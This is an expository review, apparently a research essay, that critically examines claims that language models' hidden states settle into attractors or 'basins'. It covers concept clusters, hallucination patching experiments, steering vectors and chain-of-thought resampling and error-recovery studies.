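An ordinary transformer, unlike a looped one, does not repeatedly apply one update rule that could let its state settle. But different prompts about the same subject can still reach similar hidden states at the same layer. Chytas and Singh (2026) argue in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* that these states converge on attractors, with one or more for each concept.

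### How close the prompts come

The main example runs 28 questions through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The questions cover The Lord of the Rings, Narnia, Star Wars and Harry Potter, with seven on each. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share few words, but at layer 24 their hidden states fall in the same cluster.

Chytas and Singh call the average hidden state of the prompts about a subject its attractor. At each layer, they calculate

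separation = average distance between the subjects' averages − average distance of each prompt from its own subject's average

They base distance on cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors but not on their lengths. They then choose the layer with the greatest separation, which was layer 24 for the fictional worlds and layer 19 for programming languages.

Separation can increase without any convergence. If the distance between subjects grows from 0.4 to 0.7 while the spread within each subject stays at 0.2, separation rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although prompts about the same subject are no closer together. Angles can also mislead, because the angle between two vectors can shrink while the distance between them grows. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees and 1.41 units apart, while (10, 8) and (8, 10) are 13 degrees and 2.83 units apart. This matters because hidden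 states in Llama 3.1 8B grow from layer to layer, as Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found in *Transformer Dynamics*.

The clusters also group prompts by subject, not by answer. The questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom need different answers, so the model must keep enough information to tell them apart. Sharing a cluster therefore can't explain why a model repeats one particular answer. In another experiment, more relevant to consistency, Chytas and Singh combined each of several reading-comprehension examples with ten differently worded instructions. At layer 16, the hidden states clustered by example.

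### Steering a model with the averages

Chytas and Singh use the averages to control models without further training. The table shows three of their results.

| Task | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding facts about 20 invented authors | Block an answer if its hidden state is close to an author's average | Overlap with the withheld answers fell from 97.67 to 19.54; general performance fell from 62.67 to 61.34 |
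| Rewriting toxic sentences | Subtract the average for toxic text at layer 16 | Toxicity fell from 71.60 to 37.66; a text-quality score based on word overlap fell from 73.15 to 61.27 |
| Generating training examples | Vary the hidden state for each source example | A small model trained on them scored 69.28% on yes/no questions, against 64.16% with ordinary sampling |

They also made the model translate computer code by adding the average for the target language at layer 19, with no instruction to translate.

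These results show that the averages contain information that later layers use. They don't show that the averages are attractors, because a vector can steer a model without drawing nearby states towards it. In the toxicity experiment, the researchers subtracted the vector at every token, so they never tested whether the state returns after a single push. Their description of steering also has a pull built in. If a state x would normally change at the rate f(x), steering it towards a target y changes the rate to

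f(x) + λ(y − x)

With a large enough λ, the state will move close to y even if f has no attractor there.

One of their arithmetic results fits the attractor account poorly. They tried to make the model subtract 2 from three-digit numbers by adding a vector that represents this operation. A vector averaged over examples of all lengths worked 19% of the time, compared with 43% for one made from three-digit examples. If each cluster had a wide basin, later layers should have pulled the blended vector into one of those basins.

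### Contraction mappings and iterated function systems

Chytas and Singh use contraction mappings to apply attractor language to layers with different weights. A contraction shrinks the distance between any two points to at most L times what it was, where L is below 1. The earlier residual bound for Sudoku solvers relies on the same condition. For example, x → x/2 + 1 halves every distance. Starting from 0 and 10, it gives 1 and 6, then 1.5 and 4, then 1.75 and 3, and both sequences approach 2. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that repeating a contraction always leads to a single fixed point, under mild conditions on the space.

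An iterated function system uses several contractions. At each step, it applies all of them to every point in a set and combines the results. For example, if the contractions are x → x/3 and x → x/3 + 2/3 and the starting set is all the numbers from 0 to 1, the first step leaves the numbers from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1. The second leaves four pieces, each a ninth as long as the original interval. Continuing forever produces the Cantor set, a fractal that is the system's attractor. Any other bounded starting set leads to the same fractal.

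A transformer instead applies each layer once, in a fixed order. Applying the first of these two functions and then the second moves every number from 0 to 1 into the interval from 2/3 to 7/9. In the opposite order, they end up between 2/9 and 1/3. A sequence of different contractions can therefore bring points together, but where they gather depends on the order, and the next function may move them elsewhere.

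Contraction also can't hold across all prompts, since it would bring prompts about Harry Potter and Star Wars together too. Chytas and Singh therefore propose a separate system for each concept. But every prompt passes through the same weights, and selecting the right system already requires recognising the concept. A single function can contract within several regions, as tanh(2x) does near each of its two attractors. Measurements are needed to determine whether a transformer's layers do this.

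### Measured or assumed

Chytas and Singh report that prompts about the same subject are much closer together at the chosen layer than at the start. They infer that the layers in between are contractions, but the clustering doesn't show this.

They also fit a contraction to the data. For each concept, they look for a matrix M and a vector t such that repeatedly applying v → Mv + t carries the prompts' initial states to their states at layer 24. They require M to be contractive, so they assume the property in question. Any tight cluster will also give a good fit, because setting M to zero and t to the cluster's average sends every prompt to the middle of the cluster in a single step.

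In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) took a more direct measurement of the same model by calculating each layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a tiny change in the layer's input affects its output. Every layer had some expanding directions, and even one means that a layer isn't a contraction. In layers 5 to 19, expanding directions made up 17% to 30% of the total.

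Across the whole network, however, disturbances were squeezed into about seven effective directions out of 4,096. Training seems to cause this. In another model, OLMo 3 7B, the number of effective directions fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards.

The rule (x, y) → (3x, 0.01y) squeezes without being a contraction, because it removes nearly all differences in y but triples those in x. A transformer that works similarly could bring together prompts that differ in wording while keeping prompts about different subjects apart. However, Fernando and Guitchounts gave each layer one token at a time, so their Jacobians leave out an important factor, the effect of attention to earlier tokens.

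### A simpler explanation and how to test it

Any network that classifies its inputs well must map many of them to similar states. A function that counts the letters in a word returns 3 for both "cat" and "dog", but 3 isn't an attractor, because the function takes words and returns numbers, so it can't be applied to its own output. Grouping questions about Middle-earth is similarly useful for a language model's task, because their answers use related words and facts, and this explains the clusters without any attractors.

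The choice of layer 24 also counts somewhat against a resting state. The clusters are most separated at that layer, so they must be less distinct by the same measure in later layers, whereas an attractor should hold states once they arrive.

Researchers could test this by running layer 24 repeatedly on its own output. If the clusters are attractors of that layer, states should stay in them and return after small perturbations. There is no reason to expect this if the network only sorts its inputs in one pass. If the test finds no attractors in layer 24, several layers together might still have them, so it would be worth repeating blocks of layers too.

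Another test would push a Lord of the Rings state partway towards the Harry Potter cluster at an earlier layer, then follow it to layer 24. The attractor account predicts that small pushes will fade and that larger ones will send the state to the Harry Potter cluster. The test would have to block attention to earlier tokens after the push, so that the model could not recover the state by drawing on the question again. Recovery would then show that the layers themselves correct the state. A few feedforward steps can also correct errors, so only the repeated-layer test would show whether the corrected state persists.

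### Moving hidden states to new positions

The 2025 experiment by Fernando and Guitchounts comes closest to such a disturbance test. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found the two directions in which the states varied most. They gave the model the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." At a chosen layer, they replaced the hidden state with points from a grid, typically 10 by 10, on the plane defined by those two directions, and followed the resulting paths for up to six layers.

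States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered fairly well, while those moved at layers 0 and 31 often ended up far from the original path. In a later conference version, however, Fernando and Guitchounts reported that layers 0 and 7 pulled states back towards their original positions and that later layers carried them elsewhere. They called this result preliminary. Layer 7 is the only layer where both versions report recovery. The failure at layer 31 is weak evidence in either case, because it is the last layer and leaves almost no time to recover.

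The design also limits what recovery can show. Each replacement discarded everything about the state except its position on the plane, and the researchers judged recovery mainly on that plane. They tested only one prompt, so they couldn't tell whether different prompts have competing basins or whether the model pulls most texts towards a common path. They acknowledge that such large changes may not reveal how the model responds to subtler ones.

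In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) use "basin" more cautiously, to mean a set of hidden states that lead to the same output. They say this isn't a basin of attraction in the strict sense. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, they switched off attention's contribution from a chosen layer onwards. Predictions generally changed less when they started at a later layer. They suggest that attention selects a region and that later processing mostly refines the state within it. But some of the decline comes from the test's design, since starting at the last layer removes only one attention update, compared with twelve when starting halfway through.

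### A comparison with animal cortex

Thornhill (2026), in *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, asks how much of a system's next state comes from outside input and how much from its own present state. The analysis fits the equation

next state = A × present state + B × input + noise

to recordings from animals and to the hidden states of five language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how much of the variation in the next state the input explains alone, and how much more the present state adds.

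| System | Explained by input | Added by present state |
|---|---|---|
| Rat orbitofrontal cortex | 10% | 73% |
| Monkey entorhinal cortex | 0.2% | 24% |
| Rat frontal cortex and striatum | under 8% | about 27% |
| Five language models | 48–56% | 26–33% |

The models appear to be driven mainly by input, but this depends on how many numbers are used to describe the input. Thornhill used two per time step for the animals and eight per token for the models. When two of the models were reanalysed with only two numbers, the input's share fell from 56% and 58% to 19% and 20%, and the models' own state became the larger influence. When eight numbers were used for both animals and models, the models still differed from rat orbitofrontal cortex. The analysis also follows successive tokens at a fixed layer, so it doesn't test whether prompts converge across layers.

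Thornhill also looked for a change at the moment of decision. In one set of recordings, rats listened to clicks and decided which side had more. According to the University of Utah, the rat's brain eventually begins to act independently of new sounds, as if it has already made a choice. After this point, the largest eigenvalue of A rose from about 0.90 to 0.93, so a disturbance shrank by about 7% per step instead of 10%. Activity became more persistent, but this doesn't show that the brain settled into an attractor, because slower decay would, if anything, mean a weaker pull back towards a fixed point.

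Thornhill found no significant rise in the language models as they generated answers. But the uncertainty intervals were at least 0.5 wide, while the median rise in the rats was 0.016, so the test could easily have missed a similar change. The study therefore doesn't establish that the cortex has an attractor at the moment of decision, or that language models lack one.

A controlled experiment with small networks gives clearer evidence that architecture matters. Thornhill trained three recurrent and three feedforward designs, including a transformer, to nearly equal accuracy on the click task. When the task included a silent delay after the clicks, the typical change in the eigenvalue was higher in every recurrent design than in any feedforward one. Networks with nearly the same accuracy can therefore have different internal dynamics.

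## True and false completions of the same prompt

A language model can complete the same prompt correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" 20 times. Three completions were right, such as "Naypyidaw", and 17 were wrong, such as "Yangon". The model starts from the same hidden states every time, so the difference must come from sampling.

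In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) argues that false completions (hallucinations) form a deep basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. If so, it should be harder to correct a run that has started to go wrong than to push a correct run into error.

### Prompts that branch

Akarlar sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts at a temperature of 0.7 and sorted them into true, false and other by searching for key phrases. Twenty-seven prompts were classed as branching, meaning they gave at least two true and two false completions. According to the individual counts, these included 12 of the 14 prompts with a false premise (such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,"), 8 of the 22 about invented people, places and theories, and 4 of the 14 factual ones.

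Akarlar then compared the next-token probabilities of true and false runs. They were identical before the first token and usually differed sharply right after it. Akarlar treats this jump as a sign that the model has settled into one basin.

The runs have to diverge once different words enter the context. Any competent model will give different probabilities for the next token after "Naypyidaw" than after "Yangon". The runs can't diverge gradually before that point, because two runs with the same text have the same hidden states. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the first different token, not what causes the split.

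A false answer can also persist because the model's later text stays consistent with what it has already written. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually answered certain yes/no questions in their first token. When that answer was wrong, they often justified it with claims that they identified as false when asked about them separately.

### Copying a hidden state between runs

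Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves a hidden state, and puts it in the same place in the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Paris", that state carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions.

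Akarlar patched between true and false runs of the same prompt, using eight of the branching prompts with three trials each, for a total of 24 trials per combination of layer and direction. In the main experiment, Akarlar replaced one layer's hidden state at step 1, when the model processes the first token it has generated, and then let the model continue.

Copying a state from a false run into a true one made the completion false in up to 87.5% of trials (at layer 20), whereas the reverse copy made a false completion true in at most 33.3% (at layer 24). When Akarlar patched layer 20 at four consecutive steps instead of one, the share of false completions that became true rose from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that a single intervention can move a run into the false basin, but moving it out takes sustained intervention.

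However, an answer can be easier to break than to repair even without a basin. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit that needs two components to both be right. For instance, to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a model has to recognise both words. Spoiling either component breaks the answer, but if both are spoiled, restoring only one doesn't repair it.

### The ordinary odds of a false answer

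A more serious objection is that the patched prompts usually produce false answers anyway. When Akarlar sampled them again without a patch, only 10.4% of completions were true. A patch that only made the model answer again, with the same odds, would therefore "repair" about one false run in ten and "spoil" most of the true ones.

The patched prompts also seem more likely to produce false answers than branching prompts in general. In the original sampling, the 27 branching prompts gave true completions 32% of the time and false ones 55%. Even the eight with the fewest true completions gave them 16% of the time on average.

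The published results for individual layers make it possible to compare the two directions more fully. Averaged over all 28 layers, the outcomes are almost identical:

| Final completion | False state copied into a true run | True state copied into a false run |
|---|---|---|
| True | 15% | 16% |
| False | 68% | 67% |
| Neither | 17% | 17% |

About two-thirds of the patched runs ended in a false answer, whether they had started true or false. Fresh draws with the same odds would produce this pattern. A deep basin could also produce mostly false answers in both directions, but it gives no reason to expect such similar proportions.

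Controls could separate these explanations, but Akarlar ran them only for repair. States from true runs of other prompts repaired 12.5% of false runs, the same share as states from other false runs of the same prompt. Spoiling had no matching control, such as copying a state from one true run into another. Akarlar compares the lowest spoiling rate, 54.2%, with the 10.4% baseline, but that is the rate of true completions. The relevant baseline is how often a true run turns false if the model continues it from the same point without a patch.

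One part of the experiment nearly supplies this control. Akarlar also varied the patching step from 0 to 4, and reports that patches at layer 20 spoiled 58% to 67% of true runs at every step. If the steps are numbered as elsewhere in the paper, the model has read only the prompt at step 0, so true and false runs have the same hidden state and copying one over the other changes nothing. More than half of the true runs were still spoiled at that step, which strongly suggests that most of the spoiling comes from drawing the answer again.

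### Twenty-four trials per condition

The highest figures are also unreliable because each rests on only 24 trials. For the 33.3% repair rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 53%. Akarlar picked the best of 28 layers without correcting for multiple comparisons, and describes these results as exploratory.

Chance alone could account for both peaks. If patching any layer had a 68% chance of spoiling a run, the highest rate among 28 layers would reach 87.5% more often than not. If patching any layer had a 16% chance of repairing a run, the highest rate would likewise reach 33.3% more often than not. The rates vary between layers no more than expected with 24 trials each, so there is little evidence that layers 20 and 24 differ from the others.

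The same patch, at layer 20 and step 1, had a repair rate of 20.8% in one part of the study, 29.2% in another and 12.5% in a third. The apparent benefit of patching several steps is measured from the lowest of these rates. Measured from 29.2%, the rise to 33.3% would be one extra success in 24. Spoiling also rose with more steps, from 58.3% to 75.0%, which doesn't fit the claim that patching one step is enough for spoiling but not for repair.

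### Predicting false answers from the prompt

Akarlar also tested whether the model's hidden state at the end of a prompt, before it writes anything, predicts how often its completions of that prompt will be false. A linear model trained on layer 15 predicted this rate with a correlation of 0.776 on held-out prompts. Akarlar suggests that the prompt selects one of several regimes, each with its own dominant basin.

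The prediction seems to depend mostly on recognising the category of prompt. Completions were false 89% of the time for invented subjects, 50% for false premises and 23% for factual prompts. Within the first two categories the linear model had no predictive power, and within the third its correlation of 0.45 was not statistically significant. Predicting each prompt's false rate from the average of the other prompts in its category gives a correlation of about 0.84. The hidden state may contain information beyond the category, but this test doesn't show that it does.

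A model can also give both true and false answers because it assigns some probability to each. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined short factual answers from nine instruction-tuned models. In 16% to 47% of false answers, the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 20% when it began to respond, and this share rose with model size. In one example, the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave the cathedral's various names a total probability of about 50%, split between first tokens such as "Saint" and "St". But the most probable first token, at 31%, began a wrong answer, so greedy decoding chose that token.

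*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) addresses the separate question of why models give false answers any probability at all. It attributes this to ordinary statistical errors in training, and argues that benchmarks then reward models for guessing when uncertain. This explanation doesn't involve attractors either.

### A basin around an uninformative state

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, look for false answers in the geometry of hidden states across layers. They start with uninformative inputs, such as an empty prompt or the word "Hello", and average the hidden states at each layer. They call a ball around this average a hallucination basin if any state that enters it stays inside in later layers and every state inside it produces the same next-token probabilities, whatever the prompt was.

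The second property fits many false answers poorly. "Yangon", for example, is a false answer to a question about Myanmar, but it clearly depends on the question. For common misconceptions, Cherukuri and Varshney therefore propose a separate basin for each popular wrong answer.

They prove that states become trapped if each layer brings them closer to the centre, but nobody has established that real layers do this. To argue that basins form in transformers, they multiply two factors, one below 1 for normalisation and one above 1 for the rest of the layer. The product can exceed 1, as with 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, in which case the states may not move closer together.

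Their experiments use a different centre, the average hidden state of examples labelled false. They measure how well a state's distances from the true and false averages predict which kind of example it came from. The score is the chance that this method ranks a random false example as more likely to be false than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
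|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts (MuSiQue) | 0.91–1.00 | not tested | not tested |
| Factual questions (HaluEval) | 0.73–0.99 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.61–0.77 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 0.52–0.73 | not tested | not tested |
| Summaries (HaluEval) | 0.51–0.68 | not tested | not tested |

The main finding is that, in the smaller models, true and false completions separate more clearly for factual questions than for summaries or misconceptions. In the two larger models, however, separation is near-perfect for misconceptions and much weaker for factual questions. Cherukuri and Varshney tested these two models on only 1,000 examples per task. Checking a claim has a single right answer, as a factual question does, but separation on that task is poor, so having one right answer isn't enough to produce clear separation.

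Even perfect separation doesn't establish a basin, and neither do the clusters of prompts about the same subject. In three of the smaller models, the perfect scores on MuSiQue came from layers 1 and 3, after very little processing. The prompt templates for MuSiQue and HaluEval questions also contain a supplied answer, so differences in wording between true and false answers could separate the states even if the model hasn't settled into a basin.

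Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, propose nearly the opposite geometry, in which learned facts have basins and hallucinations usually occur outside them. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to remember a five-digit code for each of 1,600 invented entities. The model's hidden state was on average 22 units from the nearest stored code's centre when it recalled a code correctly, and 133 units away when it made up a code for an unknown entity. The tasks differ, so both accounts could be right in their own settings, but "hallucination basin" can't describe false answers in general.

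### Steering away from false answers

Cherukuri and Varshney also use the averages to steer models. Their method adds a vector pointing from the false average to the true one:

steered state = original state + λ × (true average − false average)

The strength λ of the push depends on how close the state is to the basin's centre and how quickly it is approaching, so states that seem at greater risk get a stronger push and others stay almost unchanged. Cherukuri and Varshney report that this lowered the probability of hallucination in three small models on factual questions, and in one of them on MuSiQue. In a separate experiment, pushing states in the opposite direction raised the probability more than pushing them in random directions did.

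However, this probability comes from a classifier trained to tell true and false examples apart by their hidden states. Moving a state from the false average towards the true one will therefore raise the probability, even if the model's answers don't become more accurate. The tests that changed states during generation also used only five prompts.

Neither experiment tests whether a state returns once the pushing stops. Preliminary work by Akarlar comes somewhat closer. Akarlar found a direction in the hidden states that distinguished true from false runs about 80% of the time, and removed it during generation. The signal returned within two or three steps, and the model still gave false answers. That resembles a return to an attractor, but the model could also have rebuilt the signal from the false words in its context.

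### A better disturbance test

An adequate test would use prompts that produce true and false completions about equally often. The Amazon prompt is a good candidate, since it gave ten of each. After each run had written its first few tokens, researchers would sample many continuations without disturbing the run, to measure how often it stays true or false. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) and *Forking Fast* (2026) use this kind of resampling to find where the odds of each final answer suddenly change.

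The researchers would then briefly push the hidden state by different amounts in both true and false runs and let the model continue. If false answers have the deeper basin, false runs should recover from larger pushes than true runs. As controls, they would copy states from true runs into other true runs and from false runs into other false runs. They would also need to choose the layers in advance and run far more than 24 trials. Akarlar recommends at least 100 for each condition.

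Varying the size of the push can locate a boundary. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved a hidden state in 50 steps from its value for one prompt to its value for another. For unrelated prompts, the model's output typically changed little at first, then jumped, then changed little again. Liang and colleagues tested stored facts in a similar way by adding noise to the model's input vectors. After training with varied wordings, the model still recalled every code when the noise was 0.5% of a vector's typical length. It made errors about 6% of the time at 1% noise and almost always at 2%.

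These experiments show how much disturbance an output can tolerate, but not that the state returns to its earlier course. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a vector added to the hidden state faded over later layers, which is closer to recovery. But fading within one forward pass doesn't show that a true or false answer would persist as the model samples many more tokens.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate recovery in the hidden state from the influence of words already written. It studied whether answers stay on topic, not whether they are true. The researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B towards an unrelated subject at every token. In 3.8% of responses, the model explicitly started again and gave a better answer while the steering continued. It never restarted in 7,892 responses without steering.

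McKenzie and colleagues then gave an undisturbed model the beginning of an off-topic answer. The model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, so off-topic text alone can trigger a correction. They also tested whether on-topic text was enough to keep a disturbed model on topic. That text explained only about half of the improvement, so some of the recovery may not depend on the recent text.

Akarlar changes runs during generation and judges the text they produce, so the experiment comes closer to an adequate test than Cherukuri and Varshney's. But without a fair baseline for spoiling, it can't distinguish a deep basin from a prompt that usually gets a false answer.

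## Chains of thought sampled many times

Completing "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" takes only a few words. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so two sampled chains of thought have many more chances to diverge. They still often end in the same answer. Researchers used this agreement before anyone explained it with attractors.

### Voting steadies answers without a basin

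Self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, samples many chains of thought and takes the most common answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this helps because a problem may have several valid routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to differ from chain to chain. For example, one chain may make a subtraction error while two others reach the correct answer by breaking the problem up in different ways.

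Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each chain independently has a 60% chance of giving the right one. The majority answer from 11 chains is then right about 75% of the time, and the majority answer from 41 chains about 90%. Majority answers also agree more often than single chains do. Two single chains agree 52% of the time, compared with 63% for majority answers from two separate sets of 11 chains and more than 80% for two sets of 41. Each chain in this example is a weighted coin toss, so the extra consistency comes entirely from majority voting.

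Voting also makes wrong answers more consistent. If each chain is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 chains is right about 25% of the time, and a vote of 41 about 10%. *PETS* (2026) defines a "self-consistency rate" as the probability that a vote of a given size picks the answer that would win with unlimited samples, whether or not that answer is correct.

Some researchers call groups of agreeing chains basins. *ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) defines a basin as a final answer together with all the sampled chains that reached it, whatever their routes. Every sampled answer then has a basin, so the term adds little to the answer distribution. The paper's results do show that majority voting can miss a right answer that some of the chains reached. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the majority answer of 24 chains from Qwen3-4B was right 94.5% of the time, but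 the right answer was one of the two most frequent 97.3% of the time.

Cai and colleagues say that voting picks the most stable basin, though a vote measures a basin's size, not its stability. In one example where the majority was wrong, 18 chains gave answer A and 4 gave answer B. When the model had to state its interpretation of the problem before solving it, B won 13 to 8.

### The claim that correct chains lie in wide basins

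In *Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics*, Awadhiya (2026) makes the stronger claim that correct chains lie in deep, wide basins and hallucinations in sharp, unstable ones. Awadhiya takes the idea from dense associative memories, which are high-capacity Hopfield networks, and treats patterns of reasoning as the stored memories.

Awadhiya's method samples several chains and gives each an energy E based on its spectral entropy, which is low when a few components account for most of a signal. It weights each chain's answer by e^(−βE), so chains with lower energy count for more. Suppose two chains with energy 2 answer "12", and one with energy 1 answers "15". With β = 1, "12" gets a total weight of 0.27 and "15" gets 0.37, so "15" wins. With β = 0, every chain counts equally and the method becomes an ordinary majority vote.

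The method raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 on GSM8K from 84.7% to 90.1%. Majority voting also usually beats greedy decoding, so the gain alone isn't evidence for basins. Comparing β = 0 with larger values of β on the same chains would be more informative. Even if the weights helped, that would show only that low-energy chains are more often right. A basin's width is the size of the disturbance it can absorb, and weighting finished chains doesn't disturb them.

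Akarlar, by contrast, describes false completions as the wide, stable basin and correct ones as easily lost, though that patching experiment lacked a fair baseline. Cai and colleagues tried to pick answers by the coherence of the chains' hidden states, and often did worse than a plain vote.

In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured how far hidden states move from one token to the next and from one layer to the next. In Qwen3-0.6B, both movements tended to be larger in correct chains than in wrong ones, especially near the end. This is the opposite of what one would expect if correct reasoning settled into a resting state. But the difference was weak in models not trained for long reasoning, so the result may not apply to Phi-3.5. The movement between tokens also depends partly on which words the model writes.

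### Cutting a chain and resampling the rest

A more direct way to look for a basin in written reasoning is to cut a chain partway through, sample many continuations, and count how often each answer results. If 95 of 100 continuations give the same answer, the answer was largely settled by that point.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* resampled GPT-3.5's responses from every token. At each position, it tried up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations for each. This took about a million tokens per response.

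In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until about the 34th token, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, the correct answer. Then the model wrote "Mia", beginning a false statement that the actress was Mia Sara, and almost every continuation from there ended with that name. Some turning points were less obvious. In one maths problem, the most common answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by".

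Such turns are more common in some tasks than in others. The researchers found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses when the model had to join the last letters of four names, in 27% of responses to grade-school maths problems, and in no responses to a simple puzzle about coin flips.

Sampling the continuations helps find these points because it shows which choices affect the answer. Uncertainty about the next token isn't enough, since the next token can be uncertain even when the choice makes no difference to the answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's".

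In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled from sentences instead of tokens. They chose ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated 100 continuations at each sentence. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the chain initially headed toward 20. But the first 6 is written as 110 because its leading zero is dropped, so the right answer is 19.

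The share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the share jumped. The calculations that followed had less effect, since most continuations would have done them anyway. Across the ten problems, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step generally changed the outcome more than calculations did.

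*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a general pattern in 100 problems, with a long uncertain phase followed by an abrupt turn to confidence. But before averaging the chains, the researchers aligned them at the point where each one's uncertainty fell most sharply. Noisy curves that decline gradually would also show a sudden drop when aligned and averaged this way.

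### Why every chain commits

Commitment would appear even if nothing held a chain on course. Let pₜ be the probability of a particular final answer, given the first t tokens. Once the model has written its answer, pₜ is either 0 or 1. Before then, it is the average of the values it could take after the next token:

pₜ = Σ (probability of a token) × (pₜ₊₁ if the model writes that token)

For example, suppose the next token has an even chance of raising the probability to 0.9 or lowering it to 0.3. The present value must then be 0.6. On average the probability neither rises nor falls, and mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. A probability that starts at 0.6 still ends at 0 or 1, and it reaches 1 in 60% of chains.

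A coin-tossing game shows why agreement among continuations isn't evidence of a basin. Two players toss a fair coin, and the first to win six tosses wins the game. At 5–0, the leader wins 63 times out of 64, or 98.4% of the time. Bogdan and colleagues count a chain as converged when more than 98% of continuations agree, so the game would meet their criterion. But the game has no basin, because nothing restores the lead if it shrinks. Even if the trailing player wins three tosses in a row, the next toss is still fair.

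Over a whole chain, the squared changes in pₜ also add up, on average, to a fixed total of p₀(1 − p₀), which is 0.24 when p₀ is 0.6. A model may spread this total over many small steps or make a single jump, as GPT-3.5 did with Mia Sara. Resampling shows when the outcome is decided, so it can rule out that the answer stays open until the last token. But it can't show whether a chain would return to its course after a disturbance.

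The no-drift rule applies only to chains sampled in the same way as their continuations. A greedy chain can drift because it always takes the most likely token. Chains chosen for their outcome can also drift. If researchers keep only the chains that ended correctly, the probability of the correct answer must rise on average, even in the coin-tossing game.

### Inserting errors into a chain

An inserted error can reveal more, because the model did not generate it. If a chain contains a false statement and the model still reaches the right answer, it must have corrected or ignored the error in the later text.

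*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three responses to a false claim inserted into a model's reasoning. In one example, the inserted sentence says that the Golgi apparatus produces a cell's energy. The model may carry on reasoning about mitochondria as if the sentence weren't there, explicitly correct it, or accept it and give the wrong answer.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran a large test on nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut correct chains at five points, between 10% and 90% of their length. At each cut they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own chain eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five of the eight answers were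 right.

Most of the models recovered nearly every time. The two strongest recovered more than 99% of the time, even when five wrong steps were inserted with some of the model's own reasoning between one step and the next. Sentences expressing doubt, such as "Wait, that's not right", normally made up about 15% of a chain. Their share rose sharply after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences.

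Rewording the chain without changing its content did the most consistent damage. It halved the share of sentences expressing doubt, and the models continued in the same assured style. Most of them wrote much shorter chains, and their accuracy fell. If basins depended on the content of the reasoning, a change of style should disrupt a chain less than a false statement does.

These experiments show that the models strongly tend to reach the right answer, but they do not show that the chain returns to its earlier course. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so a model that abandoned the chain and started again would usually pass the test too.

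They also had models continue each other's disturbed chains. Consistent with this explanation, recovery depended almost entirely on which model continued the chain. The smallest model recovered 65% of the time from its own chains and 67% of the time from those of QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the time from the small model's chains and 99% of the time from its own.

Access to the question also affects recovery. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted distracting reasoning and found that the beginning of a chain was critical for recovery. Keeping the model's original first paragraph, which restates the question and adds no new information, raised average recovery above 83.5% for all but two models. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted misleading text at the start of the reasoning, and models struggled to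 recover from it, according to von Recum and colleagues.

Recovery rates may also be inflated because another model wrote the errors. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that artificial edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with choosing one of the model's own continuations that had the desired content. A model may be more likely to disregard a sentence it didn't write than a mistake of its own.

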